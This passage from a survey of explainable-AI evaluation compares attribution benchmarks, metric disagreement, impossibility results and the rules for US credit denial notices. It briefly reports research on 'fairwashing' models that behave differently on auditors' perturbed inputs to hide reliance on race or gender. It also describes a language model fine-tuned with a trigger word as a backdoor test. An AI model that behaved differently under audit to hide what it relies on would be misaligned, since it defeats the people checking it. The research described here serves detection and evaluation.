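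Coefficients also depend on the units. If $a$ were recorded in units a tenth of the size, its value would be 2 and its coefficient 0.2. Ranking by coefficient would then put $b$ first, while the Shapley values would stay at 0.4 and 1.0.

OpenXAI's perfect score for integrated gradients therefore looks odd. The standard method multiplies the average slope by the feature's distance from the reference value, which gives 0.4 and 1.0 in the example. OpenXAI probably used a version without that multiplication. If so, one software setting could move the method from the top of this ranking to near the bottom.

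### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since the methods use different scales. One recalled a loan denial in which two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the applicant.

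Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. This pattern arises largely because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a reference value, as in the example of $2a + b$.

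Differing definitions don't account for all the disagreement between explanation methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels in almost unrelated orders (0.001). On the tabular data, disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger.

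Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. Fourteen said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Half of those relied on personal rules of thumb, such as preferring recent methods or well-documented software, and 36% had no way to decide. Only 14% suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

Bordt and colleagues argue that attribution methods should be treated like statistics such as the mean, each of which summarises a complicated object in its own way. Since the methods give such different results, they can't all be precise versions of the same everyday idea of importance. On this view, anyone who builds a benchmark that ranks methods by "importance" has skipped the step of specifying what the numbers should measure.

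### What Shapley values can't reveal

In the linear example, anyone who knows the inputs and their averages can convert between Shapley values and coefficients. Dividing the Shapley value of $a$, 0.4, by the distance of $a$ from its average, 0.2, gives the coefficient, 2. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conversion fails with more flexible models.

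Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns 50 a score of 0.6, and the reference applicant, who earns 0, a score of 0.2. SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute the difference, 0.4, to income. But at an income of 50, the score might still be rising with income, or it might have peaked at 45 and be falling. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would raise the score.

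The theorem extends this to many features, under three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
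2. Some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of values the user is asking about.
3. The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the input, it must include models that behave that way there and follow various piecewise linear functions further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst cases over all the models in the set. The theorem states that

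$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with 0.5 for both. The proof works like the loan example. Changing the model far from the input can give the attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes, or linear models, which don't meet the third condition. It also concerns only worst cases, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the network's response, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad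 and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

This makes Shapley values risky in practice, though it doesn't make them wrong, because they aren't meant to show whether a small increase would help. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome, which doesn't follow.

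### Masks drawn by people

For photographs, researchers often compare an explanation with a mask, an outline that a person has drawn around the object, instead of using a known model. DFKI's catalogue classes this comparison as a test of plausibility. Anyone who uses it to test faithfulness must assume that an accurate model relies on the same parts of the photograph as people do.

XAI-Units shows how this can go wrong. Its image generator places shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced set, every object appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced set, certain objects tend to appear on certain backgrounds, so a network can use the background as a clue. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each set and measured how much of the attribution from integrated gradients fell on the object:

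| Network | Training pictures | Share on the object | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Balanced | 95% | 86% |
| Convolutional | Imbalanced | 53% | 93% |
| Vision transformer | Balanced | 68% | 82% |
| Vision transformer | Imbalanced | 49% | 96% |

The second network probably relies on the background, and the heatmap correctly shows this. Someone who used the mask as an answer key would instead conclude that integrated gradients explains this network much worse than the first. The 68% for the vision transformer is ambiguous because the network may use the background even with balanced pictures, or the heatmap may be inaccurate. This network was trained rather than built by hand, so there is no known correct explanation to check the heatmap against.

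DFKI's catalogue mentions a recommendation to test only predictions that are correct and confident. This removes some bad cases, but it would have kept many of the horse pictures with source tags, which the classifier labelled correctly by relying on the tags.

### AXE: a score without an answer key

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to answer keys in general, arguing that a good metric should let the best explanation change with the input and with the model. A mask fails the second requirement because it is the same for every model. They argue that coefficients fail both, because OpenXAI uses the same coefficients for every prediction and its metrics often can't distinguish between models. For example, with two features, an explanation that ranks the first above the second gets a perfect score whether the coefficients are 0.99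 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

The second complaint applies to metrics that compare only ranks and signs, and comparing the actual numbers would fix it. The complaint about using one key for every prediction is valid for contributions, which vary with the input, but not for slopes, because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere.

Rawal and colleagues also reject metrics such as PGI that test a model on altered inputs. PGI adds random noise to an input, and LIME fits its explanation to the model's behaviour on similar noise, so PGI favours methods that work like it. In the HELOC table, the same four methods lead on both PGI and the coefficient key, but this bias makes the agreement between the two rankings weaker support for the key than it seems.

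Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data and the model's predictions for it:

1. For each input, take the $n$ features that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the $k$ other inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's prediction for the original input from its predictions for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input. The score is the share of correct guesses.

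For example, suppose a model predicts 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For an input at (2, 2), if the explanation names $x_1$, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, so the explanation scores close to 1. If it names $x_2$, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, where the predictions are split between 0 and 1, so it scores about 0.5.

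#### Hidden discrimination

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive, which decide by race or gender on real data but switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. Those methods then report the harmless feature as most important. This practice is called fairwashing. In ten set-ups with lending and crime data, a metric passed if it scored the true explanation above the false ones. PGI failed in three set-ups, PGU in seven and AXE in none. AXE scores ranged from 0.955 to 1.000 for the true explanations and from 0.680 to 0.765 for the false ones.

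This is strong evidence that AXE resists this particular attack. Despite the paper's title, the test relied on planted answers, since the researchers knew which feature each model used.

AXE has a weakness that the test doesn't reveal. It measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, but a feature can predict the output without the model using it. If a model used race, and postcode closely tracked race in the data, an explanation that attributed the output to postcode would score almost as well as one that correctly attributed it to race. ROAR has a similar problem because it also measures information in the data.

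#### Models that make the same predictions

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to Rashomon sets, groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. A bank choosing between two equally accurate models might want to know which one uses gender. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation should reveal such differences, and that a metric shouldn't reward giving every model in the set the same explanation. As evidence, they reinterpret the 2025 fairwashing experiment, since its deceptive models form a Rashomon set with the openly discriminatory ones.

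AXE can help the bank only where the models' predictions differ, because its score depends just on the data, the predictions and the explanation. If one model uses gender, another uses a close proxy for it, and both make identical predictions on the dataset, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both. To tell the models apart, the bank would have to look inside them or try inputs in which gender and the proxy don't match, and Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid such inputs.

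### From simple models to large ones

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that methods may perform differently on real models than on hand-built ones, and their results show this even for small networks. On conflicting features, Shapley value sampling had less than a third of the error of integrated gradients on the hand-built network (0.055 against 0.175). On ordinary networks trained on the same data, integrated gradients had slightly less error (0.060 against 0.068). Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many units, so the slope rarely drops to zero. The trained networks also made mistakes, so some of the error may come from the networks rather than the explanations.

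Their largest test uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, so a good explanation of that response should credit the trigger word. They made two versions, one of which follows the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The share of the attribution that fell on the trigger was:

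| Method | Less reliable trigger | More reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking is the same for both versions, which is encouraging, since stable rankings made ImageNet useful. But integrated gradients, which was perfect on several of the small networks, comes last here. The test also suits feature ablation, which removes one part of the prompt at a time. If the trigger word appeared twice, removing either copy might change nothing, so ablation could miss both.

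Linear models are an even weaker guide, because their Shapley values and slopes can be converted into each other. OpenXAI's coefficient test therefore can't reveal the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found in neural networks. A method that fails on a simple model has a definite weakness or a software fault that developers should investigate. Passing means much less, because a large model may combine many behaviours that the simple tests examine one at a time. Researchers can narrow the gap between simple tests and large models by planting known mechanisms in more realistic models, as some have done with circuits in language models.

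Researchers can also get an answer key from a large model by running it many times, if the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this for questions such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Their example watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method can't produce an answer key for a whole heatmap.

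## LATEC: comparing explanation methods across architectures and types of data

OpenXAI and XAI-Units test explanation methods mainly on small models of tabular data. People also want explanations of models that analyze satellite photographs, organ scans or scanned receipts, and those models differ in both design and data. Yang and colleagues suspected that this diversity is one reason explanations are hard to benchmark. Running the same methods and metrics on many kinds of models and data can test that suspicion.

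Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, did this on a large scale with a benchmark called LATEC. It covers three types of data:

- Images: ImageNet photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures.
- Volumes: small three-dimensional medical scans made of cubes called voxels.
- Point clouds: sets of 1,024 points in space that trace the surface of an object, such as a plane.

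LATEC uses three datasets for each type of data, with two convolutional networks and one transformer for each dataset. Klein and colleagues explained these models with 17 methods and scored the explanations with 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics, including pixel flipping and ROAD, measure faithfulness. Six measure robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Three measure complexity, which is how much a person has to take in from an explanation. In total, LATEC has 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and model, with 50 scores for each.

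### Each type of data needs its own tests

Some methods don't run on every model. Three of the 17 use attention weights, so they work only on transformers. Grad-CAM and two related methods are hard to adapt to point clouds, so Klein and colleagues didn't use them on that data. This leaves 17 methods to rank on an image transformer but only 11 on a convolutional network for point clouds. Even among transformers, Nishankar and colleagues could run two attention-based methods on only one of their seven designs, because the other six lack the single global attention matrix that these methods need.

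The metrics also had to change. A deletion test can paint a pixel black, but a point in a cloud has only a position, and it can't be deleted because the network takes a fixed number of points. So Klein and colleagues moved each "removed" point to the centre of the object. For 3D data they also replaced ROAD's filling, which averages neighbouring pixels, with random noise. A ROAD score for a photograph and one for a point cloud therefore come from different tests.

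In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced a harder version of this problem with models that read scanned documents. Such a model can combine the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image, and each needs its own replacement value. The researchers tried several candidates and kept those that hurt the model's accuracy least, because they took a larger drop as a sign of unfamiliar input. This rule is reasonable, but it also favours replacement values that leave much of the information in place.

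Graph neural networks work on items and the links between them, such as bank accounts and payments. Removing a link can mean deleting it from the graph, or keeping it but blocking the message passed along it. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) scored the same explanations under both definitions. The scores often differed, and which definition gave the higher score depended on the model and the output measured.

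Metrics for different types of data can also share a name by accident. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) lists two metrics called Sufficiency. LATEC's measures whether inputs with similar heatmaps get the same prediction, while DocXEval's is a removal test.

### Do the metrics agree more than chance?

Metrics use different scales, and a few extreme scores can dominate an average, so LATEC compares ranks:

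1. For each method, metric, dataset and model, take the median of the 50 scores on a common scale.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and models for one type of data.
3. Rank the methods separately under each metric.
4. For each method, report the mean and median of its ranks across the metrics for one property, such as faithfulness. Report their standard deviation too, as a measure of disagreement.

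To find out how much disagreement is normal, Klein and colleagues compared the ranks with random ones. If a metric ranked $n$ methods at random, the standard deviation of any one method's rank would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2-1}{12}}$$

This is about 4.9 for 17 methods. They used Levene's test, a standard way to compare spreads, to check whether a method's actual ranks were closer together than this. They ran it separately for each property, dataset and model, with a threshold that random ranks should pass about 10% of the time.

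On images, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. They passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT. A researcher who tests one of these last four methods with a single metric could easily get a result that another metric would reverse.

Klein and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between metrics to similarities between the way a method works and the way a metric tests it. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the model's score falls. On images, it ranked 3rd of 17 under Region Perturbation, a metric that also replaces whole patches. It ranked 12th under Insertion, 15th under Deletion and 16th under pixel flipping, which change the picture in much smaller steps.

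Metrics can also agree on a low rank because a method was run with too few samples. The metrics in LATEC largely agreed that KernelSHAP was poor on images, with a median faithfulness rank of 15. But LATEC ran KernelSHAP with only 10 samples (altered copies of each image) to estimate the importance of 196 patches, while Saifullah and colleagues used 200. The metrics may have correctly identified a bad estimate, which is little evidence of how KernelSHAP performs with enough samples.

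### Which methods came out on top

Expected Gradients did best overall. It works like integrated gradients but averages over many reference inputs drawn from the data, so nobody has to choose a single one. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it. These are some of the faithfulness rankings, where halves are ties:

| Method | Images, convolutional (of 14) | Images, transformer (of 17) | Volumes, convolutional (of 14) | Point clouds, convolutional (of 11) |
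|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 14 | not run |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 14 | 13 | not run |
| LIME | 14 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

Klein and colleagues describe Expected Gradients as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. This holds for images and mostly for volumes, but Expected Gradients ranked last on the convolutional point-cloud models. LIME ranked last on convolutional image models but near the top on point clouds. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on the type of data.

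The earlier studies had contradictory results for Grad-CAM. Differences in models and metrics could explain this, but data type can't, because all the studies used images. In LATEC, Grad-CAM ranked 3rd for faithfulness on convolutional image models and in the middle on transformers, and the faithfulness metrics disagreed strongly about it. Its robustness rank fell from 2nd of 14 methods on the convolutional models to joint 12th of 17 on transformers. Nishankar and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM and its relatives have limited robustness on transformers with global attention.

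LATEC also contradicts an earlier result for VarGrad, which did best in the ROAR experiments on ImageNet. In LATEC, adding VarGrad to other methods did not substantially improve faithfulness.

#### Simplicity measured one pixel at a time

The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, which made Klein and colleagues suspicious. The metrics ranked many Grad-CAM and attention heatmaps poorly, even though these heatmaps look compact to a person. They gave the best ranks to LRP, which marks a few separate pixels.

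All three metrics use only the values in a heatmap, not their positions. One measures how unequal the values are, one measures their entropy (how evenly the importance is spread), and one counts how many exceed a threshold. Shuffling the pixels changes none of these scores, so a single blob over a dog's face scores the same as the same values scattered over the whole picture. The blob scores worse than a few isolated specks, although a person would probably find the blob easier to understand.

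Klein and colleagues suggest that the metrics may suit the small images they were designed for, but not larger ones. They recommend new metrics or careful user studies. Here, the researchers had the least trust in the metrics that agreed most.

### Disagreement persists within one architecture

Klein and colleagues found that the metrics did not come much closer together on a single model and dataset, as they should have if diverse architectures and data caused the disagreement. On volumes, the average standard deviation of the faithfulness ranks was between 3.07 and 3.61 for the three models and between 3.19 and 3.55 for the three datasets. They concluded that no single architecture, data type or dataset had a substantial effect on how much the metrics disagreed. The explanation method being ranked mattered more.

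This is strong evidence that the variety of architectures and datasets doesn't explain the disagreement between metrics. Even if a committee chose one architecture and one dataset, the metrics would still conflict.

The conclusion is less secure for data types, because a shorter list of methods leaves less room for ranks to differ. The table compares the reported spread of faithfulness ranks with the spread expected from random ranks, calculated from the formula above:

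| Data | Model | Methods ranked | Reported spread | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes | 3D ResNet-18 | 14 | 3.07 | 4.03 |
| Volumes | 3D EfficientNet | 14 | 3.41 | 4.03 |
| Volumes | Simple3DFormer (transformer) | 17 | 3.61 | 4.90 |
| Point clouds | PointNet | 11 | 2.90 | 3.16 |
| Point clouds | DGCNN | 11 | 2.97 | 3.16 |
| Point clouds | PC Transformer | 14 | 3.55 | 4.03 |

A rough comparison suggests that the faithfulness metrics agree less on point clouds than on volumes. The raw figures for point clouds are slightly better, but they are closer to what random ranks would give. The main finding, that the metrics disagree considerably, holds for both.

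### Meta-Rank: the same metric, different winners

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only one kind of metric, a deletion test, and checks whether the test's ranking of methods stays the same when the model or dataset changes. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, applies eight methods to 13 combinations of convolutional network and image dataset. It tests each combination once with the most relevant pixels removed first and once with the least relevant removed first, which makes 26 test cases.

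They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was above 0.8:

| What changed | Strongly correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

For example, guided backprop was among the better methods for a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet, but third from last for the same design trained on food photos. ROAD didn't solve the problem either, since no two of its rankings were strongly correlated in a smaller check with four test cases.

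LATEC's finding about disagreement and Meta-Rank's finding about changing rankings can both hold, because they concern different quantities. Suppose two metrics rank methods A, B and C on two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric X | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Metric Y | C, B, A | A, B, C |

The two metrics disagree by the same amount on both models, but under either metric, the best method on one model is the worst on the other.

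Another result from LATEC does conflict with Meta-Rank. Klein and colleagues report that, within one type of data, rankings usually carry over between datasets and architectures, with Grad-CAM, its relatives and LRP as the main exceptions. Part of the conflict comes from the standard applied, because Klein and colleagues found positive correlations between architectures, which is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.8. With eight methods, moving the first to fifth place and the next four up one place lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.76. LATEC's summary ranks also average over many metrics, which hides changes under individual ones.

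Newer results are closer to Meta-Rank's. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers, including recent designs that neither LATEC nor Meta-Rank covers. On a test that compares heatmaps with boxes around objects, Grad-CAM and related methods scored best on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. When the researchers used exact outlines instead of boxes, they found that much of the apparent advantage came from the boxes being too easy to hit.

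The ranking can change from one model to another even when the test is sound. Duan and colleagues saved copies of a network at different stages of training and got nearly the same ranking each time, so the differences between models probably aren't just random noise. One method may really describe a VGG-19 better and another a ResNet-18. But the metric may also respond differently to the two networks, and without ground truth researchers can't tell these two causes apart.

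### What averaging can fix

Both benchmarks deal with conflicting results by combining them. LATEC averages ranks over metrics. Meta-Rank looks at each pair of methods and calculates $P$, the share of test cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$. It then looks for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If $p$ beats $q$ in 20 of 26 cases, its score should be about 1.2 higher. Eight methods give 28 such equations, so the final scores are generally a compromise between them. Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07, while Deconvolution came last with −3.97.

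Combining results certainly makes a ranking steadier. Whether it makes the ranking more valid depends on the errors. Suppose each of $k$ metrics gives a score made up of a method's true quality $q$, an error $b$ that all the metrics share, and an error $\varepsilon_m$ of its own. The average is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\varepsilon_m$$

If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, the last term shrinks as $k$ grows, but $b$ stays the same. Duan and colleagues hope that more varied test cases will neutralise the bias from removing pixels. That would work if the bias favoured different methods in different cases. But if deletion tests consistently favour the same kind of heatmap, using 26 of them won't reduce the bias.

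LATEC's three complexity metrics share an error, since they all ignore the position of pixels. Among its faithfulness metrics, Pixel flipping, Insertion and Deletion work in similar ways and tend to give similar rankings. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues designed to correct a flaw in tests of this kind, is negatively correlated with them. In an average, the three similar metrics outweigh ROAD. Klein and colleagues reduce this risk by using many different metrics and reporting the standard deviation, but the mean rank still depends on how many metrics of each type they include.

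Agreement between metrics is weak evidence of validity for the same reason. Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics on document models, and occlusion scored best overall. All five metrics replace parts of the input, using the same replacement values as the explanation methods. Occlusion measures importance in the same way, so it has a built-in advantage. The researchers did have good reasons to discard two other metrics, since Monotonicity was zero most of the time and Infidelity gave most methods almost identical scores.

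The methods they compared also gave conflicting results about which inputs a model relied on. For a model that sorts scanned documents into types, raw attention suggested that up to 80% of the most important features came from the page image, while integrated gradients suggested that the model relied mainly on the text. Averaging over metrics can rank these two methods, but it can't show which description of the model is correct.

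Time series allow a more direct check, because researchers can plant the informative part of a signal themselves. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared deletion-type scores with scores based on the planted positions. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. Some of the conflict could arise because the planted positions are ground truth about the data, and the model may have used other clues. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that averaging more deletion tests would give the right answer.

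#### When metrics test different claims

Averaging also assumes that the metrics measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics often don't. An explanation that highlights a word could mean that the word is enough to produce the prediction, or that the prediction depends on it. Sufficiency, a common metric, tests the first meaning by keeping only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness tests the second by removing them.

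Suppose a model scores how negative a film review is. It adds 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful", and 0.3 if it contains "boring". A review with all three words scores 0.9:

| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "boring" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping only "awful" preserves more of the score, so "awful" ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing "awful" doesn't change the score, because "dreadful" is still there, so "boring" ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Neither metric is wrong. Averaging the ranks produces a tie, as averaging over replacement values did for $3a + 2b$.

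Metrics for written explanations conflict as well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used two faithfulness metrics to check the one- or two-sentence explanations that language models give for their answers. Across all its datasets, one metric passed an explanation and the other failed it in 50.4% of cases, about as often as two fair coin flips would disagree. If the metrics test different claims, combining them won't measure either claim better.

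Some researchers now aim for a good average across metrics. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains a model to produce explanations, using faithfulness metrics to filter out poor training examples. It then reports the new method's average rank across ten faithfulness metrics. A good average rank shows that the method has learned to score well on such metrics, even where they share errors.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that when metrics diverge, researchers should state which property takes priority in the intended use, and why, instead of averaging the metrics. In the film review, someone who wants to know whether "awful" alone would make a review negative should use sufficiency, and someone who wants to know what would happen if the reviewer deleted the word should use comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues likewise argue that the choice between metrics must depend on what people will use the explanation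 for.

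## Credit denial notices: what one application asks of an explanation

If the right faithfulness metric depends on what people will use an explanation for, the choice should be easiest where that use has written rules, as it does in US consumer credit. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why in an adverse action notice, and federal rules govern the notice's content.

### What the law requires

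The duty to explain a credit denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require reasons, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it denies credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Several details matter for anyone who wants to test a notice:

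- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.

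The CFPB describes two methods that lenders may use to select reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. One uses the average for applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the notices. One is to discourage discrimination, since a lender who must state the real grounds for a refusal will find it harder to refuse someone because of race or sex. The other is to educate applicants, so they can correct an error in their records or improve their chances next time. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives a recent change of job as an example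 of a reason applicants would benefit from knowing.

The duty still applies after two recent changes in policy. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew many guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two about these notices: *Circular 2022-03* (2022), on decisions by complex algorithms, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023), on the use of sample forms. Both circulars had quoted the accuracy requirement from the official interpretation, which remains in force.

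The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the new rule ends enforcement against disparate impact, meaning policies that look neutral but harm a protected group. The rule also clarifies the ban on discouraging applicants and limits special-purpose credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues report that the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic did not change. Lenders who use complex models therefore have less official guidance than in 2024 but the same duty to be accurate.

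### Three ways to score one notice

An accurate notice faithfully explains the lender's model, so researchers could try to evaluate it with an existing metric. Let $x$ be the application and $s(x)$ the model's score in favour of denial.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies to explanations that give every factor a number. It measures how badly those numbers predict changes in the score:

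$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers and $I$ is a change that the tester subtracts from the application. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in score that the explanation predicts, and the inner square brackets contain the actual fall. The measure averages the squared error over many such changes, so lower is better.

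The other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, need only a set of named factors, $R$. Both come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that read text. As in the film review, sufficiency keeps only the named factors and comprehensiveness removes them. Both measure the fall in the score, so a good notice has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

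In these formulas $x^{R}$ is the application with only the factors in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the application without them.

Suppose a lender's denial score starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.5 if the applicant's card balances or total debt are high, and 0.3 if the credit history is short. All three hold for one applicant, whose score is therefore 0.9. The notice may name one reason:

| Reason named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
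|---|---|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| High total debt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Short credit history | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The short history scores highest on comprehensiveness, while the balances and total debt tie for the highest score on sufficiency. Balances and debt are interchangeable here, like "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review, but in this case the choice of metric determines what a lender tells someone about a refused loan.

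An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries, so it doesn't settle the matter. One explanation might give balances, debt and history the numbers 0, 0 and 0.3, which is how far the score falls when each factor is removed alone. Another might give them their Shapley values, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. If the tester removes one factor at a time, the first explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the second about 0.04. If the tester removes all three together, the score falls by 0.8. The Shapley values add up to exactly 0.8, so the second explanation has an infidelity of 0. The first explanation's numbers add up to only 0.3, so its infidelity is 0.25.

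### What the word "faithful" leaves open

Measurement error can't explain these conflicts, since the model is fully known and every number in the example is exact. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate, but only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy, and a list of factors doesn't specify one. In the example, listing the high balances could mean that they were enough for a high score, which is true, or that the score depended on them, which is false.

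They propose writing every measure in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Each $\omega$ is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, and $\nu$ determines which comparisons the tester makes. The rule $\ell$ determines what response from the model counts in favour of the explanation $e$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. For the three measures above, the choices are:

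| Measure | Claim about the model | Comparison | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The numbers predict how the score changes | Inputs altered in ways the tester selects | Average |
| Sufficiency | The named factors are enough for a high score | The input with only those factors | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The score depends on the named factors | The input without those factors | One comparison |

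Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this way, including AOPC from pixel flipping and PGI and PGU from OpenXAI. AOPC and comprehensiveness use the same rule, a fall in the score, and differ only in which features the tester removes. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that the three measures in the table can conflict even when the model is simple. They give three explanations of the same output from a made-up model with four features, where adding a feature never lowers the score, and each measure ranks a different explanation highest.

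Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreement between measures that test different claims from two other kinds. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use methods with different errors. Better measurement would help only with the errors. When two measures test different claims, Shanklin and colleagues look for grounds to choose between them in the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

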